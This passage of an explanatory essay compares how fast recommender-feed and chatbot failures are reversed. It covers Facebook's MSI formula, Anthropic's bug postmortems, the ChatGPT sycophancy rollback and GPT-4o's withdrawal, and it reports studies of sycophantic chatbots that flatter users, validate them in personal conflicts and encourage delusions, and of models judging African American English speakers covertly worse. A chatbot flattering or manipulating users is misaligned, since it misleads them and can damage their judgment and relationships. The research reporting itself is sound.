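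In *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, Iyer and Schroeder (2023) question the measures those studies used. Ravi Iyer spent more than four years at Meta working on the social effects of its products. He and Juliana Schroeder argue that people's settled attitudes rarely move in a few months, whatever changes on one app. They cite an internal Facebook study, with a larger sample than the election experiments, in which big changes to the algorithm had no effect on users' answers to general questions about well-being. The company's researchers concluded that they probably couldn't rely on such questions and suggested asking about specific experiences with content. Answers about specific experiences respond faster to a change of feed, but they measure what people encountered, so showing that it harmed them requires further evidence.

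Studies of immediate reactions have found negative effects. Milli and colleagues reported in 2025 that Twitter users felt angry or sad when they viewed the political tweets the platform recommended, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports a similar mismatch between users' values and what they are shown, and suggests it may arise because users reply to posts they dislike in order to argue. A ranking formula that rewards predicted replies would then show them more of these posts, because it scores an angry reply the same as a friendly one.

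A browser extension lets researchers rearrange a feed without the platform's help. In an experiment on X published in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used one to change the rank of posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. After ten days of seeing such posts lower in their feeds, users' feelings towards the two parties had moved 2.1 points closer on a 100-point scale.

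Stray and colleagues extended the method to 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned each user to the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One ranked posts higher if a classifier rated them as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and ranked insults and moral outrage lower. Another added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum. Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, equal to two and a half years of its usual growth in the United States. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not change.

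The effect of 0.027 that Stray and colleagues report is compatible with the Meta experiments, because it is below the 0.03 that Cunningham gives as their upper limit. The true effects may be close together even though the Meta experiments detected none. The result of Stray and colleagues is also fragile. By the simple rule, detecting an effect that small takes about 22,000 users per group, although repeated surveys of the same people reduce the number needed. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

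All these experiments changed or removed an algorithm that users already had. Gauthier and colleagues also switched one on, for X users who had chosen the chronological feed. These were about a quarter of the active users they recruited in 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 people to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before. Among people new to the algorithmic feed, opinions on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on opinions (0.017 standard deviations). Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

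Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, whom they then followed. Posts from accounts a user follows keep appearing after the algorithm is switched off. If they are right, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off will miss much of its initial effect on users, and the company can't undo that effect by restoring the old feed.

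This finding rests on the small part of the sample that had started on the chronological feed, about 1,200 participants. Two groups of 600 give 80% power only for effects of about 0.16 or larger. Significant results from small experiments tend to overstate the effect, and the confidence interval here runs from 0.04 to 0.21. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently from those who keep the default.

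Interference between users is harder to deal with, because it affects large experiments as much as small ones. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, points out that people who post learn from a ranked feed what will spread. If a newspaper starts writing angrier headlines because the feed promotes them, users in both groups of an experiment will read those headlines, so comparing the groups won't show the effect.

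*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) tries to measure effects of this kind by estimating how a whole online debate would have looked under a chronological feed. In its estimates, the debate becomes consistently less segregated, even though Gauthier's team found no change in the polarisation of individuals. Unlike a randomised experiment, this method depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved.

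Outside researchers also have trouble getting data. They either depend on what a platform gives them or work independently, usually with small samples. CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021) reports that Facebook gave a group of social scientists a dataset that accidentally left out about half of its American users. Researchers who had relied on it to study elections learned of the error from the company.

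### The dispute over YouTube and radicalisation

Researchers have tested for years whether YouTube's recommendations draw viewers towards extremism, and they still disagree. Li and Gao cite a 2020 audit by Ribeiro and colleagues, which traced pathways to radical material through recommended channels, and a 2021 study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, which used panel data recording what real people watch.

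An audit can show that a pathway exists without showing how many people take it. Suppose one recommendation in ten is bad, which is roughly the average in the audits that Hilbert's team pooled. A program that follows five recommendations at random has a 41% chance of meeting at least one bad one (1 − 0.9⁵). Real viewers may mostly click on channels they know. If only one of their clicks in 50 (an invented figure) leads to something bad, the chance over five clicks is about 10%. Viewing records capture what people actually watch, but a person who watches extremist videos may have gone looking for them.

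Later work has mostly weakened the original claim. Gauthier and colleagues' review of earlier research says that studies of YouTube's algorithm have found little evidence of filter bubbles, which are feeds that confine people to one point of view. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that short exposure to one-sided recommendations had limited effects on polarisation in their experiments. Hilbert and colleagues found audits in which one bad recommendation led to more, but also found that good recommendations were even more likely to lead to more good ones.

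This evidence counts against a large effect on the average viewer, but only weakly against an effect on a few susceptible people. If recommendations raised the share of viewers who become extremists from 0.10% to 0.11%, there would be 10,000 more extremists for every 100 million viewers, and a study would need 1.7 million people per group to detect the increase. YouTube has enough viewers for such a study, but people become extremists slowly and it is very hard to tell reliably who has become one, so its engineers can't yet be sure whether there is a fault to repair.

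### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented failure of a recommender feed began when Facebook tried to improve its own. In 2017, its users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. Metz reports from internal documents that late that year the company built a new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), in little more than a month. It launched the change publicly on 11 January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. Staff also hoped to stop the decline in activity.

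| Interaction | Points in the first half of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, including "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Substantial comment, message or reshare | 30 |

These are Metz's figures. Hagey and Horwitz report a value of 30 points for some replies to invitations in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the Wall Street Journal article that first described the documents. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A substantial comment from one stranger to another was therefore still worth 9 points.

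The scale didn't distinguish hostile responses from friendly ones, so an angry emoji counted as much as a loving one, and a furious comment as much as a kind one. The weights were based on surveys of more than 69,000 people, but Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, noted that the document describing this work doesn't mention asking them about the content of posts or comments.

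The change worked by some of Facebook's own measures. The fall in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Then people who wrote for the feed began to complain. In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so it had its own reasons to complain.

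Facebook's staff checked the complaint and reported in a November 2018 memo that BuzzFeed links drew more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. They found the same pattern across 13 other popular publishers and sites. In April 2019, other researchers at the company reported that political parties in several European countries blamed the change for making their campaigns nastier. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative.

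This evidence varies in strength. The parties were describing their own behaviour and had an interest in blaming Facebook for it. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the 15 months it covers began just after the clashes over Catalan independence, which alone could have caused a rise. The strongest evidence came from Facebook's tests of a fix. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", promoted a post if people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. When engineers reduced its influence on civic and health posts, false content spread less.

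Facebook's trials of the formula before the launch could measure how readers responded, but publishers and political parties had little reason to change what they wrote while the formula applied to few of their readers. They adapted once it applied to everyone. An A/B test on a small share of readers is badly suited to predicting that kind of response, even if the number of readers is large.

Facebook made the fixes in stages. In spring 2020, it reduced downstream MSI for civic and health posts. All reaction emojis still carried the same weight in December 2019. Sometime in the following months, the company cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 staff announced that it would fall to zero around 1 October. A planning document from July shows that staff had also considered 0.5 and had asked the communications department which number would be "more externally defendable".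 Setting the emoji to zero did not by itself change the points for an angry comment.

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Facebook launched the change | 11 January 2018 |
| Staff documented that negative comments went with more clicks | November 2018 |
| Facebook changed the weights | Spring 2020 for civic and health posts; about 1 October 2020 for the angry reaction's reduction to zero; wider tests on political posts from August 2021 |
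| The public learned of the internal findings | September 2021, through leaked documents |

Facebook defended the change after the leak. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." The company said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, that contact with friends and family on the platform was better for well-being than the alternative, and that it was still making improvements. Another spokesperson told Metz that the change was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares.

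The election experiments give the first part of this defence some support, since none of them detected an effect of the feed on polarisation. But Facebook's staff had written a narrower complaint, that the ranking rewarded angry posts and that publishers and parties were responding by producing more of them. This could be true even if the feed was not the source of the world's divisions, and the company did not deny it in its statement.

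### Ignorance and unwillingness

About 43 months passed between the launch and the wider tests on political posts in August 2021. For roughly the first ten, until the memo of November 2018, the company didn't act because it didn't know about the problem. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire. Surveys in the summer of 2018 had already found that many users thought their feeds had got worse, but that complaint was too general to identify anger as the reason.

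The next 17 months or so, up to the repair for civic and health posts, are harder to classify. Staff knew that something was wrong and were looking for the part of the formula responsible. In April 2019, one data scientist proposed limiting posts that had travelled far from their original author, and colleagues settled on downstream MSI only later. Some of this time went into diagnosis, but the documents don't show how much went into waiting for permission.

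After April 2020 there is less doubt. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the fix beyond civic and health posts and the few countries that already had it. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook announced the wider tests on political posts about 16 months later. CJR quotes tweets by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, describing a general pattern in which executives had built large research teams to find out what was wrong, and those teams "have run into the power of the Growth and unified Policy teams".

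Zuckerberg's worry about engagement was reasonable for someone running an advertising business, but a gentler feed may reduce engagement only slightly. The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced time on Facebook by 22 seconds a day and increased time on X by 19 seconds. Those figures come from desktop users in 2024 and from different changes to the feed, so we can't use them to estimate how Stepanov's proposal would have affected engagement.

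Facebook's staff needed less than a year to find evidence that the feed was rewarding anger. Finding out how the feed affected its readers takes longer, and experiments have only partly answered that question. The company did not need that answer to change a ranking weight. Much of the delay in doing so came from a decision about priorities, and a more readable product would not have removed the conflict between reducing anger and keeping users active.

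It might have changed who could press for a decision. Facebook's users could see angry posts throughout 2018, but they could not see that an angry emoji earned five times as many points as a like. They also could not compare their feeds with what the old formula would have shown them. For almost three years after the November memo, most of the people who knew what Facebook had found were its employees.

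## What decides how fast a failure is reversed

OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's sycophantic update within four days of its full release, whereas Facebook took more than two years to reduce the points its feed formula gave to angry reactions. The gap could be because chatbots are quicker to repair than feeds, or because ChatGPT's failure was more legible, meaning that a reader could recognise it from a single output. Anyone could see ChatGPT flattering a user, but Facebook's staff had to study many posts to find out what their formula rewarded.

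Separating the two explanations takes a legible failure in a feed and an illegible one in a chatbot. Both have happened.

| | Legible | Not legible |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025: four days from full release to completed rollback | Claude's misrouted requests, August–September 2025: 30 days from the start of the error to the fix |
| Feed | Violent videos on Instagram Reels, February 2025: one or two days from the first complaints to the fix | Facebook's ranking bug, October 2021–March 2022: about five months from the first surge to the fix |

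### Violent videos on Instagram Reels

In February 2025, Instagram's short-video feed, Reels, began recommending footage of people being beaten or killed. *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* (Duffy, 2025) dates the complaints to Tuesday 25 February, while a CBS News investigation dates the flood of violent videos to the next day. Meta said on Thursday 27 February that it had fixed the error (Misra and Sriram, 2025, *Meta fixes error that flooded Instagram Reels with violent videos*).

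Users could tell that something was wrong without statistics. Some had switched on a setting meant to filter out violent videos, and Instagram had labelled many of the videos they saw as "sensitive content". One violent video might have been bad luck, since even the strictest setting offers only "less" of this material, but a whole run of them was clearly a fault. The case therefore counts as legible if one session of scrolling counts as one output.

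Meta did not explain the cause, beyond telling Duffy that the error was unrelated to the looser moderation rules it had announced in January. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company learned of the problem from complaints or from its own monitoring. But the case shows that a feed company can reverse a glaring failure at least as fast as OpenAI did.

### Facebook's ranking bug

Facebook leaves some objectionable posts on the site but ranks them lower, so fewer people see them. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), based on a leaked internal report, describes how this demotion failed. In October 2021 engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Accounts that had repeatedly shared false stories were getting up to 30% more views, and the software was also failing to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The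 engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then flared up repeatedly until the engineers fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

Someone who would normally have seen ten of these posts might have seen thirteen, and nothing on the screen showed that the extra three should have been ranked lower. The public learned of the bug only after it was fixed, when The Verge reported it on 31 March. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, treated it as one more embarrassment for the company's engineers and executives.

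Facebook's engineers, however, noticed the surge in the company's own measurements the month it began. They spent the next five months diagnosing the fault, which was hard because it kept disappearing. A more readable feed might have helped users notice the problem, but it would not have shown the engineers where in the code to look.

The size of the failure is in dispute. According to the internal report, as much as half of all News Feed views were potentially at risk. A Meta spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told The Verge that the company had detected five episodes, which coincided with small, temporary rises in its internal measures. He also said that the bug affected "only a very small number of views", according to TechHQ, because most posts are not eligible for demotion. Both accounts could be true, since faulty software can handle half of all views and change few of them. Facebook still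 gave the problem the second-highest grade on its scale of technical emergencies.

### Claude's degraded answers

Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave some users worse answers for weeks in August and September 2025, even though those users could read everything it wrote to them. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the software and servers that run the models, whose training had not changed.

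- From 5 August, software sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the error far more common. It reached 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.
- From 25 August, misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters then appeared in English answers, or errors in computer code. Anthropic reversed the configuration on 2 September.
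- Also in late August, a change to the code that selects each next word exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The software sometimes discarded the most probable word. Anthropic began reversing the change on 4 September.

Anthropic took eight days to end a legible failure, Thai characters appearing in English answers, and 30 days to end the misrouting. Both faults occurred at the same company in the same season, and the difference fits the idea that legibility speeds up repair. But the compiler fault was no easier to see than the misrouting, and Anthropic began removing it after about ten days. Anthropic also corrected the misrouting within six days of the traffic change that made it common.

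A failure that affects more requests can be detected from fewer rated answers, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Claude gives bad answers to 10% of requests normally and to 30% of misrouted ones (both figures are invented). If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate of bad answers rises from 10% to 10.16%. By the rule for comparing two rates in an A/B test, Anthropic would need about 570,000 rated answers from before the change and the same number from after it to detect that rise. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises to 13.2%, and about 1,600 answers from each period are enough.

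Users' experiences also varied more than these averages suggest. Once the software sent a request to the wrong server, it tended to send follow-up messages there too, so some people got bad responses throughout a conversation while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. Each bug produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints appeared to contradict one another.

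Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also made it harder for engineers to read the bad conversations, because they limit access, especially to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. The people trying to repair a chatbot may therefore be unable to read the answers its users see.

Users' detailed reports helped Anthropic "identify and isolate these bugs", and the company thanked them on its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025). Users were less good at guessing the cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that people speculated the company was deliberately limiting quality or had quietly changed its models. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand.

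A similar failure occurred in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again attributes it to three changes, which affected different users at different times.

| Change to Claude Code in 2026 | Introduced | Reversed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waiting times | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
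| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic had made the first change deliberately and announced it inside the product. When users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, the company first tried making the setting easier to find, then restored the old default. Anthropic therefore spent much of that month defending a trade-off it later called wrong.

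The bug in the second row made Claude forgetful and repetitive. It had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. An unrelated experiment and a change to the display had hidden the bug from staff. When Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty code with enough context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. If that result holds for other bugs, better models may speed up diagnosis even where reading the outputs doesn't help.

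### What a handful of cases can support

In the two-by-two table, both legible failures lasted days, while the illegible ones lasted a month or more. Neither kind of system was consistently repaired faster. The feed was repaired sooner than the chatbot when the failures were legible, and later when they were illegible.

These four cases are weak evidence that legibility speeds up repair. If two of the repairs were going to be fast and two slow regardless of legibility, both fast ones would still be the legible cases one time in six by chance. The cases are not a random sample, because illegible faults that engineers fix quickly rarely make the news. The durations are also measured from different events: a release, the first complaints, the first error and the first surge.

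Exceptions to this pattern are easy to find. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. Nobody could have detected that from a single answer, but the company removed the instruction after four days because it was already investigating other complaints. Grok's sexualised images of real people were plain to see, yet they stayed online for months. The size and suddenness of a failure may also explain part of the pattern. The flood on Reels was large and abrupt, while Facebook's ranking bug was intermittent.

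The table is better evidence against the claim that chatbots are faster to repair simply because they are chatbots. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that a larger share of failures are legible in chatbots than in recommender feeds. Testing that would require counting all the failures in each system, including those nobody has noticed.

### How a company undoes a change

Once a company knows which change to undo, how fast it can do so depends on where the change is stored. Ranking weights and system prompts are the quickest to reverse, since an edit to either affects the next page or answer. But an edit to a prompt may have side effects. Anthropic spent several weeks testing its instruction to keep answers short and saw no loss of quality. It found the harm only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests.

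The system prompt may also have contributed to the sycophancy in OpenAI's update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a post in which Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model, said it had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If so, the overnight edit removed part of the cause as well as hiding the symptoms.

Rolling back a faulty model takes longer than editing text, because the company has to move a very large service's traffic onto the earlier version. OpenAI spread the GPT-4o rollback over a day to keep the service stable. A rollback also removes the whole update, including the good changes.

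Rolling back a change is crude, but it doesn't require a company to understand the change. Anthropic rolled back a change to its word-selection code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, even though it had not managed to reproduce the fault in that model. Rollback works best soon after a release, when few other changes could be responsible. Facebook's ranking bug had entered the code in 2019 and had no noticeable effect for two years. By the time engineers saw the surge, going back to the code from before the bug would have meant discarding two years of other work.

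Even a known fix can take time to reach everyone. Anthropic fixed its routing on 4 September but did not finish deploying the fix to every platform until 18 September.

A failure takes longest to reverse when it comes from the training data or the reward signals and is present in every saved version of the model. The company then has no good version to restore, so it has to retrain the model. Georgetown Law quotes the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo as saying that fully dealing with sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models "rather than a quick fix".

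### What a rollback leaves in place

A rollback undoes an update but leaves any fault the old version already had. Suppose the old version of a chatbot flatters users in 10% of conversations where it should disagree, and an update raises this to 30%. Restoring the old version brings the rate back to 10%. The remaining flattery may now be harder to notice, because users compare the chatbot with the worse version they just used.

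ChatGPT had problems of this kind before the April update that OpenAI withdrew. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the company's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having extraordinary conversations with the chatbot. The senders believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was "shedding light on mysteries of the universe" (The Star, 2025). The rollback therefore returned users to a model that may already have been encouraging delusions.

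Georgetown Law likewise concludes that sycophancy was a problem across the industry before April 2025 and remained one afterwards. The four-day repair reversed only the sudden increase in sycophancy. Georgetown Law also says that OpenAI published only general descriptions of its later fixes, which outsiders could not check.

Instagram's fix also addressed a surge in violent recommendations but not their usual level. CBS News found more than 600 accounts posting short videos of real violence between February and April 2025, and users complained of unwanted gore in their recommendations both before and after 26 February. Instagram suggested over 300 of these accounts to users, although its software had already flagged some of their posts. Meta told CBS News that its policy is not to recommend violent content.

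The surge also had effects that correcting the ranking doesn't undo. Matthew Furman, a student who ran more than 40 pages of graphic videos, estimated that he gained about 200,000 followers that day. People who follow an account can keep seeing its posts after the company stops recommending it to strangers, as Gauthier and colleagues found with political accounts on X.

### Revenue and attachment

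A company that can reverse a failure may still hesitate because the faulty version earns money or users want to keep it. At Facebook, Zuckerberg's unwillingness to give up much engagement held back the wider repair of the 2018 formula. Gore on Instagram presents a similar conflict. Furman told CBS News that his violent videos always had the best engagement, and he thought the algorithm pushed them for that reason. Parents suing Meta allege that it deliberately shows young users gripping material, including violence, to keep them on the app.

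Companies with nearly identical feeds can make different choices about gore. CBS News searched for the same 30 or so terms on Instagram and TikTok, and found 116 relevant accounts with 4.4 million followers in total on Instagram, compared with 40 accounts with 132,000 on TikTok. TikTok bans videos of death and injury, while Instagram puts many of them behind a warning. A gap this wide suggests that much of the gore on Instagram reflects its rules and how it enforces them rather than a technical limit of feeds, although the search terms may have suited one site better.

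Chatbot companies face commercial pressure too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarising the New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI optimised ChatGPT to increase use. Chatbot users can also resist a fix because they have become attached to a particular version, including the traits its maker wants to remove. This kind of resistance is less familiar from feeds.

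OpenAI met this resistance when it launched GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o from most users. Some had relied on the old model for work and others for company. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, in a post with 10,000 upvotes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that other users announced they had cancelled their subscriptions. By Sunday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to bring the model back, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that it had returned by the following Tuesday. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a post in which Altman called it "a mistake" to suddenly withdraw models that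 people used in their work.

So OpenAI reversed its decision in about five days, nearly as fast as it had reversed the sycophantic update. This time, the reversal brought back the model that had more of a reputation for flattering users. Reacting quickly to public complaints helps users only when they are complaining about something that is bad for them.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts on X from the nine days around GPT-4o's withdrawal. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with the model and 13% described depending on it for work, with some doing both. Many users objected most strongly to having no choice. The posts came from 381 accounts that had all used the protest's hashtag, so the percentages describe committed protesters, not ChatGPT users in general. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts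 and found users asking for longer notice, slower retirement and ready replacements. Keeping the old model as an option would meet most of these demands, but it would also leave the people most attached to that model exposed to any fault in it.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers users' attachment itself a safety concern, because a model tuned to their emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Reversal can also hurt people. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a Harvard study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts written in the 30 days before and after two updates, the launch of GPT-5 and the February 2023 removal of erotic role-play from the companion app Replika. Replika made that change after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors.

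| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". De Freitas pointed out that words such as "depressed" in a post are not a diagnosis. People who post on these forums are also probably heavier users than most, and some of the extra negative posts about ChatGPT may have been ordinary complaints about GPT-5's quality. But Replika's case shows that a change made to protect some users can distress others who had done nothing wrong.

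Withdrawing a model probably does more harm to users the longer a company waits. OpenAI's sycophantic update was fully available for about four days, too short for many people to come to depend on it. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for about 15 months when OpenAI first tried to withdraw it. A fault that users can recognise but enjoy may therefore become harder to remove while the company decides.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that people could adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of newer models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this share could still be about 100,000 people. OpenAI had left GPT-4o available to software developers, and some of the model's admirers were using that access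 to build their own replacements.

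## Chatbot harms that no single transcript shows

Anyone who read Grok's praise of Hitler could see that the chatbot had failed. Other chatbot harms, like many harms of feeds, are statistical, meaning that they show only as a difference between groups or over time. A single transcript can hide a harm when the user notices nothing wrong, when the harm builds up over many conversations, when the chatbot treats some users worse than others, or when it gives everyone much the same answer.

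### Failures that users don't notice

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) measured how often a conversation goes wrong without any overt sign from the user. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof kept the English conversations, removed immediate refusals and anything tagged as explicit or adversarial, and randomly sampled 100,000 of the rest.

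The researchers read samples to define the kinds of failure, then used language models to label the conversations. Three models first marked the turns of each conversation with signals, 50 about the chatbot (such as acknowledging a correction) and 13 about the user (such as expressing frustration). Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of the signals, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had shown any sign of the failure. By this method, 63% of the conversations contained a failure.

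| Kind of failure | Conversations | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible: the user gave no overt sign | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |

A company that relied on complaints and corrections would therefore miss about four in five failures. In one common pattern, the chatbot pursues a different goal from the user's, but its answer is plausible enough that the user says nothing. In another, it confidently states something false, often citing real-sounding sources, and the user accepts it. Visible failures were over-represented in software development, where many users are experts and can check whether the code works.

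The 79% figure partly reflects the format of the data. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no later chance to object. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. The most common pattern was an abrupt end to the conversation, but satisfied users also leave without commenting.

The labels are consistent but not necessarily correct. In a test on 10,000 conversations, the models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels when they saw only the signals, and on 86% when they read the conversations instead. The signals summarize each conversation briefly, which leaves the models less to disagree about.

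WildChat's answers came from very old models, so Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four models available in early 2026. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. Some of this improvement may come from the judging. The judge, Opus 4.6, was far more capable than the models that wrote the WildChat answers, but it was also one of the four new models, so it judged some of its own answers. A model that states something false in an answer may well miss the error when checking it.

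The two failure rates for the original answers are also hard to reconcile. If 41.7% of single-message conversations failed and the overall rate was 63%, about 98% of the longer conversations must have failed. Both rates are best treated as rough, although judging alone is unlikely to explain a fall as large as the one in the rerun.

An expert could recognise many of these failures in a single transcript, so they are not strictly statistical harms. A doctor could spot a wrong dose, for example, but the patient who received it could not, and the doctor never sees the transcript. Even an expert could not detect the harms in the rest of this section from a single transcript.

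### Advice that adds up

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines chatbots that take the user's side in personal conflicts. The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts by people who, in the view of other Reddit users, had behaved badly. On average, the models told these people they were not at fault in 51% of cases. One such reply is weak evidence of sycophancy, because there is no established answer to check it against and a reasonable friend might say the same. Cheng and colleagues note that this kind of sycophancy is therefore hard for users or developers to judge from an individual query.

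They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, people in the sycophantic group rated themselves about one point more in the right, and they were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, so an A/B test based on ratings would have favored the sycophantic version.

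These effects came from one conversation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship, and the chatbot remembered nothing from one conversation to the next.

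People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, but those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives.

The difference in satisfaction is 0.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group will be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group only about 56% of the time. Someone comparing two such people could not tell that sycophancy had done any harm, even after reading every message that both exchanged with the chatbot.

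The evidence for lasting harm is modest. Ibrahim and colleagues listed social satisfaction in advance only as an exploratory measure. Three of their four main outcomes showed no significant effect: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above the average person. On the fourth, the sycophantic group's preference for taking problems to friends and family instead of the chatbot was 0.37 points weaker. Nobody knows whether these effects grow or fade after three weeks.

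Users are unlikely to report this problem themselves. In a separate test, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose it mostly because it seemed to understand them, and they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

### Differences between users

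A chatbot's answers can also look acceptable individually but favour some users over others. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested this with a method from the study of accents. They paired sentences in Standard American English with sentences in African American English that had the same meaning, then measured how likely a model was to describe each speaker with various adjectives. Since the meaning was the same, any difference had to come from the dialect.

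The models linked African American English with more negative adjectives, but described African Americans comparatively favourably when the researchers named the race openly. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that this gap was especially wide in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. Post-training had trained them to avoid openly racist answers, which any reader would recognise, but had not removed the statistical difference.

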